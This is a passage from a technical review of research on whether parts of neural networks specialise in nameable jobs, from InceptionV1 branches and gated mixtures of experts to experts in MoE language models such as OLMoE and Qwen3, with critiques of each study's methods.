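Filter size could also explain the pattern, because the 5 × 5 branch covers a wider area than its neighbours. Voss and colleagues raise this possibility, but they respond that although the two layers contain similar features at the same scale, the 5 × 5 branch has no curves in the first layer and no colour detectors in the second. So filter size alone doesn't determine what a branch does, though it may contribute. AlexNet is clearer evidence because its two paths use filters of the same size.

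Their proposed explanation is a feedback loop during training. If the first half of a branch happens to contain some curve detectors, the second half can most easily build features out of curves, which favours more curve detectors in the first half. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it. They did test a related idea, that branches bring out a division ordinary networks already have. InceptionV1 has no branches in its first two layers, so they analysed which neurons in those layers connect strongly to each other. The main pattern separated colour from black-and-white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its work by fineness of detail, and a small network with four branches in its first layer did so. Two branches were wholly or mostly black-and-white and two were for colour, and within each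 pair one handled finer detail.

The evidence is less clear in later layers. AlexNet's later layers also have branches, but Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters of neurons there, each in one branch, and found it hard to be sure these weren't noise. In InceptionV1, many neurons in later layers respond to several unrelated things, so counting neurons by type works badly.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) tried to get around this problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which (here 32) can be active at once. These features often match single concepts better than neurons do. In four successive layers, the features concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch mostly concerned animals. The earlier layers had features for poses and positions,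 such as an animal facing left, and the later ones had features for particular kinds of dog. In one layer, a branch with 1 × 1 filters held a large share of the colour features.

However, the animal-part features in one of these layers had only about 40–60% of their weight in the 5 × 5 branch. That is a lot for a small branch, but roughly half of each feature still lies elsewhere. Bozoukov also gives examples, not a full inventory, so we don't know how much of each branch the label "animals" covers.

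### What a gate learns to divide

A gate makes the division of labour explicit, because anyone can record which inputs go to which expert. Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021), in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, point out that earlier papers gave little evidence for their claim that mixtures of experts can be interpretable. They call a network interpretable if a person can trace an error either to the gate or to a particular expert. This requires a sensible division, such as sending each class of input to a single expert.

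In their simplest task, Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained two linear experts on six clusters of points on a plane, each a separate class. The gate consistently divided the classes cleanly between the experts only under the training rule that scores their blended output. The division was not consistently clean under the rule that scores each expert separately, which Jacobs and colleagues had introduced in 1991 to make experts specialise. Krishnamurthy and Watkins therefore reported only the blended rule for their harder tasks, so those results don't show how the other rules would have done.

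On handwritten digits, a network with five experts was accurate but used only three of them, and one expert handled most of the images. The gate divided some digits, such as 7 and 9, between two experts. The researchers then mixed six digits with six kinds of clothing. They expected the gate to separate two such different sets of pictures, but one expert handled sandals and the digit 4, and another handled a mixture of clothes and digits.

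A clean division of the digits was possible, though. The researchers split the ten digits into five pairs, trained one expert on each pair, froze the experts and trained a gate to choose among them. The gate learned to send each digit to the right expert. They then froze that gate and trained five new experts under it, and did the same with a gate from ordinary joint training. On digits, the experts under the first gate learned faster and ended with fewer errors. On the mixed pictures, they learned at about the same speed and again made fewer errors. The readable division therefore didn't slow learning or increase errors in these tests, and the failure to find it probably comes from training the gate and experts together.

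To show one way an uneven division could arise, Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained two experts on the points task at different speeds. The faster one improved sooner, so the gate sent it more cases, and the slower one had too few left to learn from. Because the researchers imposed the difference in speed, the experiment doesn't show that the division on the digits arose this way.

The clean division is also less informative than it looks. The pairs were arbitrary (0 with 1, 2 with 5, and so on), and the gate learned several other pairings equally well, so nothing in the data favours one division over another. The researchers also avoided pairing digits that are easy to confuse, such as 4 and 9, so the gate has to tell those apart. It narrows ten digits to two, and the expert makes only the last, easy choice. The reason the network mistook a 4 for a 9 would therefore lie in the gate, and the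 experts' labels would not explain it.

Krishnamurthy and Watkins describe the extreme form of this, in which an expert gives the same class for every input and the gate does all the classifying. At the opposite extreme, the gate sends everything to one expert, which effectively leaves an undivided network. Kirsch and colleagues called this module collapse. The usual remedy is a penalty on uneven use of the experts, and routers in large language models are often trained with something similar. Even use prevents collapse but doesn't make the division readable. On the digits, the penalty spread the work more evenly, but the gate still divided the 7s between two experts and the 2s between two.

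### Data with a known division

With digits, it is debatable what the right division would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, removed the doubt by making data from known rules. In their simplest version, each case has two random numbers and a label c that says which of R rules applies, and the answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

If rule 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ − x₂, the input (3, 1) gives 7 under the first rule and 2 under the second. They also built versions suited to attention and to recurrent networks. Every modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so an ideal division gives each module one rule. The researchers compared four kinds of network:

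- an undivided network;
- a modular network in which each module sees the whole case and outputs both an answer and a score for how much weight it should get;
- a modular network whose gate sees only the rule label c;
- a modular network in which the researchers fixed the ideal division in advance.

To measure how far a network was from the ideal, they used several scores, all of which are better when lower. One collapse score is 1 − R·min p(m), where p(m) is the share of all cases that module m handles. It is 1 if any module is never active. (A second collapse score averages underuse over all the modules.) One specialisation score is

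1 − I(m, r) / log R,

where I(m, r) is the mutual information between the active module and the rule. It is 0 if the module reveals the rule exactly and 1 if it reveals nothing. Another measures the distance between the observed table of modules and rules and the nearest table with one module per rule. A third changes how often each rule occurs and checks whether the use of the modules changes to match.

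Collapse and poor specialisation are different failures, as four possible divisions of four equally common rules among four modules show:

| Division | Collapse score | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module equally active on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles all the rules | 1 | 1 |
| Two modules take one rule each, one takes two, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

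In the last case, a person could still name every active module accurately, although a quarter of the network does nothing. In the second case, every module is active, but none has a function that a person could name.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules. The networks that had to learn their own division specialised better than random assignment would, but remained far from the ideal. Both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the gate only the rule label helped just slightly, even though the gate then only had to match each label to its own module. One likely reason is that every module also receives the label, so a single module can learn several rules and the network can answer correctly without a clean division.

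A modular network with enough capacity can represent the ideal division, and every training step used fresh data, so neither the design nor a shortage of data explains the gap. The modular networks usually beat the undivided one, but often only slightly. Networks with the ideal division did best most of the time, especially when there were many rules. With only a few rules, an undivided network did about as well, so in small problems, training for accuracy does little to encourage the division that a person would recognise.

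### Experts compared with human categories

Real data come without a list of rules, so researchers often compare the experts with human categories. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, did this with 350,000 quick sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. Their network compresses each sketch into 32 numbers, and a gate uses those numbers to pick an expert to redraw the sketch. They trained one version of the gate to send each category to its own expert, and another without labels, based only on how well the experts redrew the sketches.

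The network without labels redrew sketches better. Its lowest error was about 15.7, with around seven active experts, compared with 16.6 for the five experts that followed the human categories. The two divisions overlapped considerably (the correlation between expert and category was 0.802), and the differences between them made visual sense. A cat drawn as a round face went to an expert that mainly drew faces, and another expert handled eyes and other flat ovals. In a network with 23 active experts, horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils went to different experts.

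A person can name most of these parts after looking at examples, but the names describe shapes, such as "flat ovals", rather than the categories the person started with. Some parts are hard to name. The few random sketches that Nikolic and colleagues show for one of the 23 experts include cats, a face, snowflakes and a pencil. About half of the experts they provided stayed inactive, despite a penalty on uneven use.

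They also argue that the experts' division fits the data better than the human one, because a simple linear classifier could predict the expert from the 32 numbers 93.4% of the time but the category only 85.1% of the time. Part of that advantage is built in, since the gate chooses the expert using the same 32 numbers and training penalised indecisive choices, whereas the human labels came from outside the network.

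The sketches do suggest why a learned division may differ from human categories. A single expert trained on all five categories had an error of 24.0. When the researchers trained the same network on one category at a time, with the same total number of sketches, the average error was 18.4. Experts do better on cases that are similar to each other, and for redrawing, sketches are similar if their lines are. A network that had to name the object might divide the same sketches differently.

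### Modules inside ordinary networks

Some researchers look for modules in networks that have neither branches nor gates. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) treats a layer's weights as a map of connections and tests whether the neurons form groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Trained networks were often easier to divide into such groups than randomly initialised ones, and the researchers could strengthen this grouping during training with little loss of accuracy. They hoped the groups would make networks easier to interpret.

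Other methods try to make groups of neurons visible. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) give neurons positions in space and penalise long connections, so that neurons that work together end up near each other. On simple tasks, the resulting diagrams showed structure such as the composition of a formula. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applies this idea to networks that learn to make decisions, and adds ways to extract the groups and describe their functions.

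Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, checked whether groups with few connections between them also have separate jobs. They divide a layer's neurons into k clusters and compute

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

A random division into k clusters gives a C of about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained to classify small photographs, the best division into two clusters that the researchers found reached only 0.6, against 0.5 for a random one. They then trained networks, mostly with four clusters, with a reward for high C. For each cluster, they switched off all the others to see whether it was enough for a task, then switched off that cluster alone to see whether the task needed it.

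In the photograph network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups of neurons in a network trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes, so this result alone doesn't show that the method worked. In a language model trained on chemistry problems, clusters hardly specialised with or without the reward. In two other language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster usually couldn't handle an example alone, however the model was trained. Separating the connections therefore didn't make the clusters' jobs any easier to name. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the reward made every component fully separable, but the network apparently learned the same algorithm as an ordinary one.

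The method did make circuits smaller. To find the circuit for a given class, the researchers pruned away every weight that a network that classifies photographs didn't need to recognise that class. These circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. A smaller circuit leaves less to search through, but Golechha and colleagues didn't measure how well people understand the circuits.

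In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) make groups of neurons compete rather than acting on the weights directly. For each image, the network keeps the output of the most active group in a layer and sets the others to zero. Two extra training terms encourage a clear winner for each image and even use of the groups across images. Training uses class labels only in the ordinary classification error.

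On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The groups were much more informative about class than the clusters in a network trained to separate its weights, and that network was also less accurate.

The researchers also trained a version with the same two extra terms, so its groups still competed, but all the groups stayed active during training and the network silenced the losing ones only afterwards. These groups also became associated with classes, but they depended on one another and didn't work well alone. So a group can respond mainly to dogs, and be labeled "dogs", without being able to recognize dogs well by itself. Even when a group can work alone, its label describes which images it handles,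 not what it computes from them.

Saha and colleagues instead name two functions in advance and look for the part of the network that serves each. A part can be a direction in the joint activity of many neurons. (Other methods train a mask over the weights to find the ones a function needs.) Their strictest test is a double dissociation, in which removing each part must harm only the function it serves.

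The researchers applied the measure to recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from psychology. They compared the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the task of judging which of two stimuli is stronger. A higher score means a clearer separation.

| Type of hidden unit | Groups of neurons | Directions found by rotation | Directions found by a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
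| Softplus (outputs never negative) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh (outputs between −1 and 1) | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks depend on partly separate directions, but someone who labelled neurons would find no usable division. Whether the division was visible in the neurons depended on the type of hidden unit, which a diagram of the network's modules would usually leave out.

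The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because the researchers tested retrieval and did not remove anything. In one vision model, they looked for a "style" part and a "content" part. An image's nearest neighbours shared its artistic style 16 times as often in the style part as in the content part. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When the researchers sorted whole neurons into two groups instead, both ratios were close to 1. These results show that the information is separable, but not that the model uses the two parts separately. The researchers chose the names before the search, which makes the names reliable in one respect but also means the method can't reveal a function nobody thought to look for.

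## Do the experts in large language models have nameable jobs?

The largest networks that divide work among their parts are language models. Many of them, including Mixtral, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, contain mixtures of experts whose routers are trained with the rest of the network to predict the next token. Engineers use experts to save computation, so any job that an expert acquires is a by-product. Studies published between 2024 and 2026 disagree about whether people can name those jobs, even in the same model.

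### How an expert layer works

Besides its attention heads, each layer of an ordinary transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with several parallel ones, the experts. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe what happens to each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
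2. It keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest.
3. Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to one.
4. The selected experts process the vector, and the layer adds their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 and k is 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). This is a gated sum in which most of the weights are zero. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. Every layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next.

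| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Active per token | Experts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 768 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64, plus 2 always active | 6, plus those 2 | 1,664, plus 52 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 |

A determined team could inspect all 1,024 experts in OLMoE but not all their combinations, because there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight experts from the 64 in a single layer.

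### Topics, words and syntax

Jiang and colleagues recorded which of Mixtral's experts ran on different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. They saw no obvious pattern by topic, though they had expected some experts to handle particular subjects. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in almost the same proportions, and only a set of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. The choice of expert did show signs of following syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent code. In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

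*OpenMoE* (2024) reports something similar for another model. Most of the model's experts did not specialize in a subject, but there was a fairly clear division between natural languages, and some individual tokens nearly always went to the same few experts.

*OLMoE* (2024) found much more specialization by subject. It measured the share of each domain's tokens on which each expert was active, which would be 12.5% if the router used all the experts evenly. One expert in the first layer was active on nearly 100% of the tokens in scientific papers from arXiv. General web text was spread evenly over the experts. The same measurement on Mixtral showed nearly even use of the experts in every domain, so the disagreement reflects a difference between the models. The models may differ because Mixtral's experts started as copies of one ordinary network, while OLMoE's started from random weights.

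In one middle layer, expert 43 was the first choice for 92% of the occurrences of "Iran" and for most occurrences of "Armenian", "Lebanon" and "Egypt". Expert 3 received "brother", "daughter" and "husband". In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just read.

These percentages give the share of a word's occurrences that go to an expert, which can be high even when the word makes up a small share of the tokens the expert handles. Suppose a million tokens of text include 2,000 place names, and expert 43 is the first choice for 1,800 of them. If first choices are spread evenly over 64 experts, expert 43 is the first choice for about 15,600 tokens altogether, and place names make up about 12% of those tokens. Calling it "the geography expert" would correctly describe where place names go but would leave out the other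 88% of its tokens. Similarly, an expert that ran on every token would be active on 100% of arXiv without specializing in it.

### Why routing might separate concepts

Neurons in ordinary language models are often polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions because features share dimensions. In the simplest case, one number stores two features, with A as a positive value and B as a negative one. If A has strength 0.6 and B is absent, the number is 0.6 and the network can recover A. If B is also present with strength 0.4, the number is 0.2 and the network recovers neither correctly. Sharing therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, and most features of text are rare.

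A router could make sharing less necessary by sending A and B to different experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using toy networks that compress 100 independent features into fewer numbers and then rebuild them. The undivided network had 20 numbers, and the mixtures split the same total among 4 experts with 5 numbers each, 10 with 2, or 20 with 1. The undivided network packed the most features into each number, and the mixtures came closer to one feature per number as the experts multiplied. The mixtures' representations were therefore cleaner, but every mixture rebuilt its inputs less accurately than the undivided network, though the gap shrank with more experts.

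Even in these toy networks, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature free of superposition when the networks had standard random starting weights. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features have separate directions. Those directions can still run across many neurons, so someone inspecting single neurons might not notice the improvement. They say it is uncertain whether the results apply to real language models, whose features are neither independent nor known in advance.

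### Probing neurons in 12 language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in real models. They used sparse probing, which tests how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. For a concept such as "this token is a verb", they ranked neurons by how much their average activity differs between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple linear classifier on only the top k neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely, whereas needing 64 means the concept is spread across many neurons.

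The researchers tested 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and ordinary text. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Classifiers that used a single neuron often scored nearly perfectly in the mixture-of-experts models but often did poorly in dense models, which have no experts. OLMoE also beat a related dense model, OLMo-7B, that uses seven times as many parameters on each token. Models that activated a smaller fraction of their experts did better. Mixtral, for example, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3.

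However, the researchers' method of reporting results favours the mixtures. For each concept, they reported a dense model's best layer but a mixture's best expert in any layer, which in Qwen3 means the best of 6,144 candidates. They describe splitting the tokens only into a training set and a test set, so they apparently chose the best layer or expert by the same test score they reported.

Luck matters more in such a contest when test sets are small, as the experts' were. Each concept started with 5,000 tokens, but the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. In Qwen3, an expert received about 310 of these tokens on average, and a quarter of them, about 78, were used for testing. If all 128 experts in one layer had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score on 78 tokens would probably be about 90%. A dense layer with the same true accuracy, tested on 1,250 tokens, would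 rarely score above 83%.

Testing only on routed tokens can also raise scores by changing the share of positive cases. The original 5,000 tokens were half positive and half negative. If the router sends an expert mostly closing brackets, 90% of that expert's test cases might be positive for "closing bracket". A classifier that labelled every token positive would then have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced set. Unless the researchers rebalanced the classes for each expert, some of the high scores could come from the routing alone.

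Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. Leaving out tokens that weren't routed to the expert is reasonable, because they never reach its neurons when the model runs, but the result then describes the router and the neuron together. A neuron that would respond to both brackets and dates will seem to respond to only one concept if the router sends all the dates elsewhere. The test also leaves out tokens that have the concept but go to other experts, so a high score doesn't show that the model handles the concept in one place.

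The trend across models has the same weakness, because sparser models have more experts to choose from (256 in Mixtral, 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3). The comparison with OLMo-7B rules out the number of parameters as an explanation, but not the number of candidates. A fairer test would choose the experts on separate data, balance each test set, and test the dense model on equally many subsets of tokens. The toy networks give some reason to expect that part of the advantage would remain, but the probes don't show how much.

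### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest. They used weighted output rather than router weight alone because an expert with a high router weight may still output almost nothing. They gave a language model these passages and the words that the expert's output made most likely, and asked for a one-sentence label. Another language model then used the label to distinguish 10 passages in which the expert had been active from 10 in which it had not.

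They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3 and three of a model called ERNIE. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, where always answering "active" would score 0.67. The jobs were often narrow:

| Expert | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological suffixes | After "amine" in "glutamine", promotes pieces of rare chemical terms |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patent and legal citations | Promotes "patents", "applications" and "inventor" |
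| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Words that join phrases | After "and" in "boots and the like", promotes "like" |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX expressions | Promotes closing brackets |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Administrative regions of Iran | Promotes place names and census phrases |

They conclude that an expert typically handles a specific task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and that "subject" and "word" are both the wrong level of description. As evidence, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because splitting clusters can never reduce this kind of difference. If one expert promotes "Monday" and another "Tuesday", they differ when the two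 words are in separate clusters but are identical when both fall under "days". Finer categories would therefore look better even if experts weren't especially specialised in tasks.

A label may describe the passages well without describing how the expert affects the prediction, so the researchers also ran a trigger-target test. A language model, given only the label, wrote sentences containing a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In a sentence about the elephant in the room, "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers tested 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE with 20 sentences each, ranking all the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's logit.

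In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. A place in the top eight means little, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on a token and the other 56 contribute nothing. Any expert that ran and raised the target's logit at all is in the top eight. The comparison with sentences written for other experts is also weaker than it looks, because the labelled expert didn't run on 80% of these, but an expert chosen at random wouldn't run on 87.5% of tokens. However, experts ran consistently on sentences written from their own labels, far more often than chance, so the labels can predict some of the cases in which an expert runs. The researchers call the test causal, but it measures direct contributions and doesn't remove any expert to see whether the prediction changes.

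In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) intervened by increasing the router weight of one expert. To choose it, they estimated which tokens in mathematics questions mattered most to the model, then scored each expert by multiplying how often it ran on mathematics by its preference for those tokens. An expert that runs on 40% of the tokens, of which 70% are important and 30% are not, scores 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16. An expert that runs on 90% of the tokens, half of them important, scores zero. Tripling the top-scoring expert's weight raised accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions in all ten models they tried, by 3% to 45%.

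This shows that changing one expert's weight can help with mathematics. But the score doesn't compare mathematics with other subjects, so the chosen expert might score just as highly on law. The modified model was also compared only with the unmodified one, so tripling the weight of another frequently used expert might have helped too.

### The router follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation doesn't come from the router, which only multiplies a token's vector, or hidden state, by a matrix. They prove a limit on how much two tokens' router scores can differ. The limit is the difference between their hidden states along the main directions in which the data vary, multiplied by how strongly the router responds to those directions, plus a remainder that is usually small. Tokens with similar hidden states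 therefore get similar scores, while tokens with different hidden states may get similar or different scores, and measurements on five models showed both.

Experts can still be nameable despite the bound. If "legal text" is a clear direction in the hidden state, a linear router can send legal text to one expert, and "legal" will be a good name for that expert's inputs. But an explanation of the routing is only as clear as the explanation of the hidden state, which earlier layers computed.

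Their experiments are stronger evidence against simple labels. They passed solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, through three mixtures. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. The overlap of two lists is the number of shared experts divided by the number of different experts in the two lists combined, so two lists of 20 with 15 in common have an overlap of 60%. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as solutions to different problems by the same model. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped more. The way a solution was written therefore affected routing about as much as the problem it solved.

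All 30 problems were mathematical, so this is evidence against experts for particular kinds of problem but not against experts for mathematics. In another test, a text from a mathematics collection and a general web text tended to have less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, and so tended to use different experts. They accept that specialisation by subject is visible at this coarse level.

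The experts used on a prompt were also a poor guide to those used on the reply. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost identical experts while the model was reading them, but the routing diverged as the model wrote its answer to the exam question. Removing 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but the removal mattered much more when the text included replies. The researchers suspect that late layers already represent how the reply will begin, and that gpt-oss begins most replies in much the same way. An expert that seems useless or general on prompts may therefore have a distinct job when the model writes.

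Which experts handle a word also depends on context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used mostly the same experts whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think *OpenMoE* found fixed experts for each word because its model had too little training.

### A few experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that different subjects mostly use the same experts, which is not what we would expect if each expert had its own subject. They grouped 57 exam subjects into nine domains and ranked the experts in each layer by their average router weight in each domain. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between two domains' top experts, measured in the same way as for the mathematics solutions, averaged about 87%. In every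 layer, one to five experts, which the paper calls a "standing committee", ranked highly in nearly all the domains. These experts received up to 70.5% of the router weight in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but never more than 44% in OLMoE.

However, by default they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. All the questions are multiple choice, so the last token probably falls at the same point in the format whether the question is about law or chemistry. The experts that prepare a multiple-choice answer could therefore dominate in every domain, even if other experts process the legal or chemical terms earlier in the text.

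The researchers repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and again found small committees with a large share of the weight. But in six of the 14 layers for which they list both committees, the exam and web-text committees have no expert in common, and in the other eight they share one. So a few experts tend to dominate any one kind of text, but they aren't the same few for all text.

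Switching off a committee severely harmed performance. Without the committee in layer 10, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers fell from 39% to 9%, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 36%. The researchers note that they did not systematically compare this with removing other experts that the model uses equally often. The harm therefore shows that the layer depends on its most heavily weighted experts, but not that they have a special function.

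A committee member could still have a nameable job, such as handling the wording of questions, that a search for subject specialists would miss. In a small case study, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" regularly activated committee members across subjects, while chemical symbols and financial terms activated a wide range of other experts.

### Several unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) note in *RouterInterp* that text has many more topics, constructions and styles than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They ask whether the ones a single expert handles are related, as anatomy and diseases are.

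They had two reasons to expect each expert to handle unrelated features. First, features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert, just as features A and B can share one number if they are seldom present at once. Second, load balancing adds a training penalty for uneven use of experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts instead of giving each subject its own.

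To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Bozoukov applied to InceptionV1. For OLMoE, they trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing ones with 131,072. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when it would run, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size would occupy

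50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters.

The averages were 10.8 clusters in the deepest OLMoE layer tested and 11.3 in the deepest gpt-oss-20b layer. An expert's features are thus more closely related than a random selection, but they cover far more than one topic. One expert, for example, ran on both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

Both reference points are somewhat extreme. Real clusters differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance, so the experts may be even less coherent than they appear when compared with 16.6. But one broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so even a true medical expert might score well above one. The clusters also group features by meaning, not by what the expert does with them. An expert whose single job was to close brackets in LaTeX, C and web pages would still have features in several clusters.

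Lasy and colleagues used their result to write better explanations. For each expert, they took 45 predictive features and collected passages where each feature was active, some in which the expert ran and some in which it didn't. A language model wrote one description of the expert from all of these passages. Another model then used the description to predict whether the expert had run in each of 100 new passages. The expert had run in 15 of them.

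| Explanation based on | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 45 sparse features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the largest expert output (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A list of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The descriptions based on several features were the best at every layer tested, but still far from reliable. A version for gpt-oss-20b with about the same score had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. Of 100 passages, the expert would run in 15, and a user would correctly flag 9 or 10 of those and wrongly flag another 10 or 11. The sparse features account for less than half of the gain over token lists. A language model that saw only ordinary passages in which the expert ran wrote descriptions that scored 0.42.

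### One model, different answers

OLMoE was the subject of most of these studies, so differences between models can't explain why their conclusions about it differ.

| Study | Measurement on OLMoE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *OLMoE* | Share of a domain's tokens on which an expert runs | Some experts far above chance, one near 100% for arXiv |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Router weights at the last token of exam questions | About 87% overlap between subjects |
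| Herbst and colleagues | Passages in which an expert's output is largest | Most labels score above 0.8 |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict routing | About 11 clusters of meaning per expert |

The first two results can both be true, because an expert can run on nearly all the tokens of a scientific paper and still have little weight at the end of a physics exam question.

The findings about neurons and about routing can be compatible too. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert can represent each of its features cleanly even if the features are unrelated. One neuron might respond only to herbs and another only to C directives. Both would pass a test with a sparse probe, but the expert that contains them would need two labels. Clean neurons therefore don't justify Herbst and colleagues' conclusion that a person can treat an expert as a single unit.

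The same method's labels scored 0.8 in one test and 0.31 in another, largely because the tests differed. Herbst and colleagues drew their test passages from those in which an expert's output was largest. Half of the passages were positive, and a rough match with the label was enough. Lasy and colleagues sampled from everything routed to the expert, with 15% positive, and required a match in context. Under that test, 19% of the labels for OLMoE's experts scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. A label can therefore describe an expert's strongest contributions well but be wrong about most of the times it runs. Explaining why a particular expert ran on a particular token requires a label that is accurate across everything routed to that expert, and no method has yet come close to producing one.

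Experts that run together also have to be explained together. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested whether the experts selected for a token each cover a different part of its hidden state. In six models, the regions of input that different experts handled overlapped so much that the distance between two experts' regions was about the same as the spread within one. The router's selections were still better than alternatives. Replacing the selected experts with others that the model uses equally often left more of the hidden state uncovered in all 18 combinations of model and layer, typically by 28%.

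Despite this overlap, adding a token's lower-ranked experts improved next-word prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. An explanation that names only the top expert will therefore often leave out something that affects the prediction, and looking for the part of the input that only one expert handles won't show what is missing.

### Models built for single-concept experts

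Some researchers try to design experts that can be named. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) uses very small experts, with 1,024 in each of eight layers. Each expert measures its input along a single direction and writes its output along a single direction. The words that the output direction makes most likely can serve as the expert's label. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome".

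Ternovtsii and Bilak describe these experts as monosemantic by construction, but an expert's single direction may not match a single concept. When they inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts, only about 15% of the experts fell clearly into one category. Another 8% turned one kind of word into another, 12% collected very common words and fragments, and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

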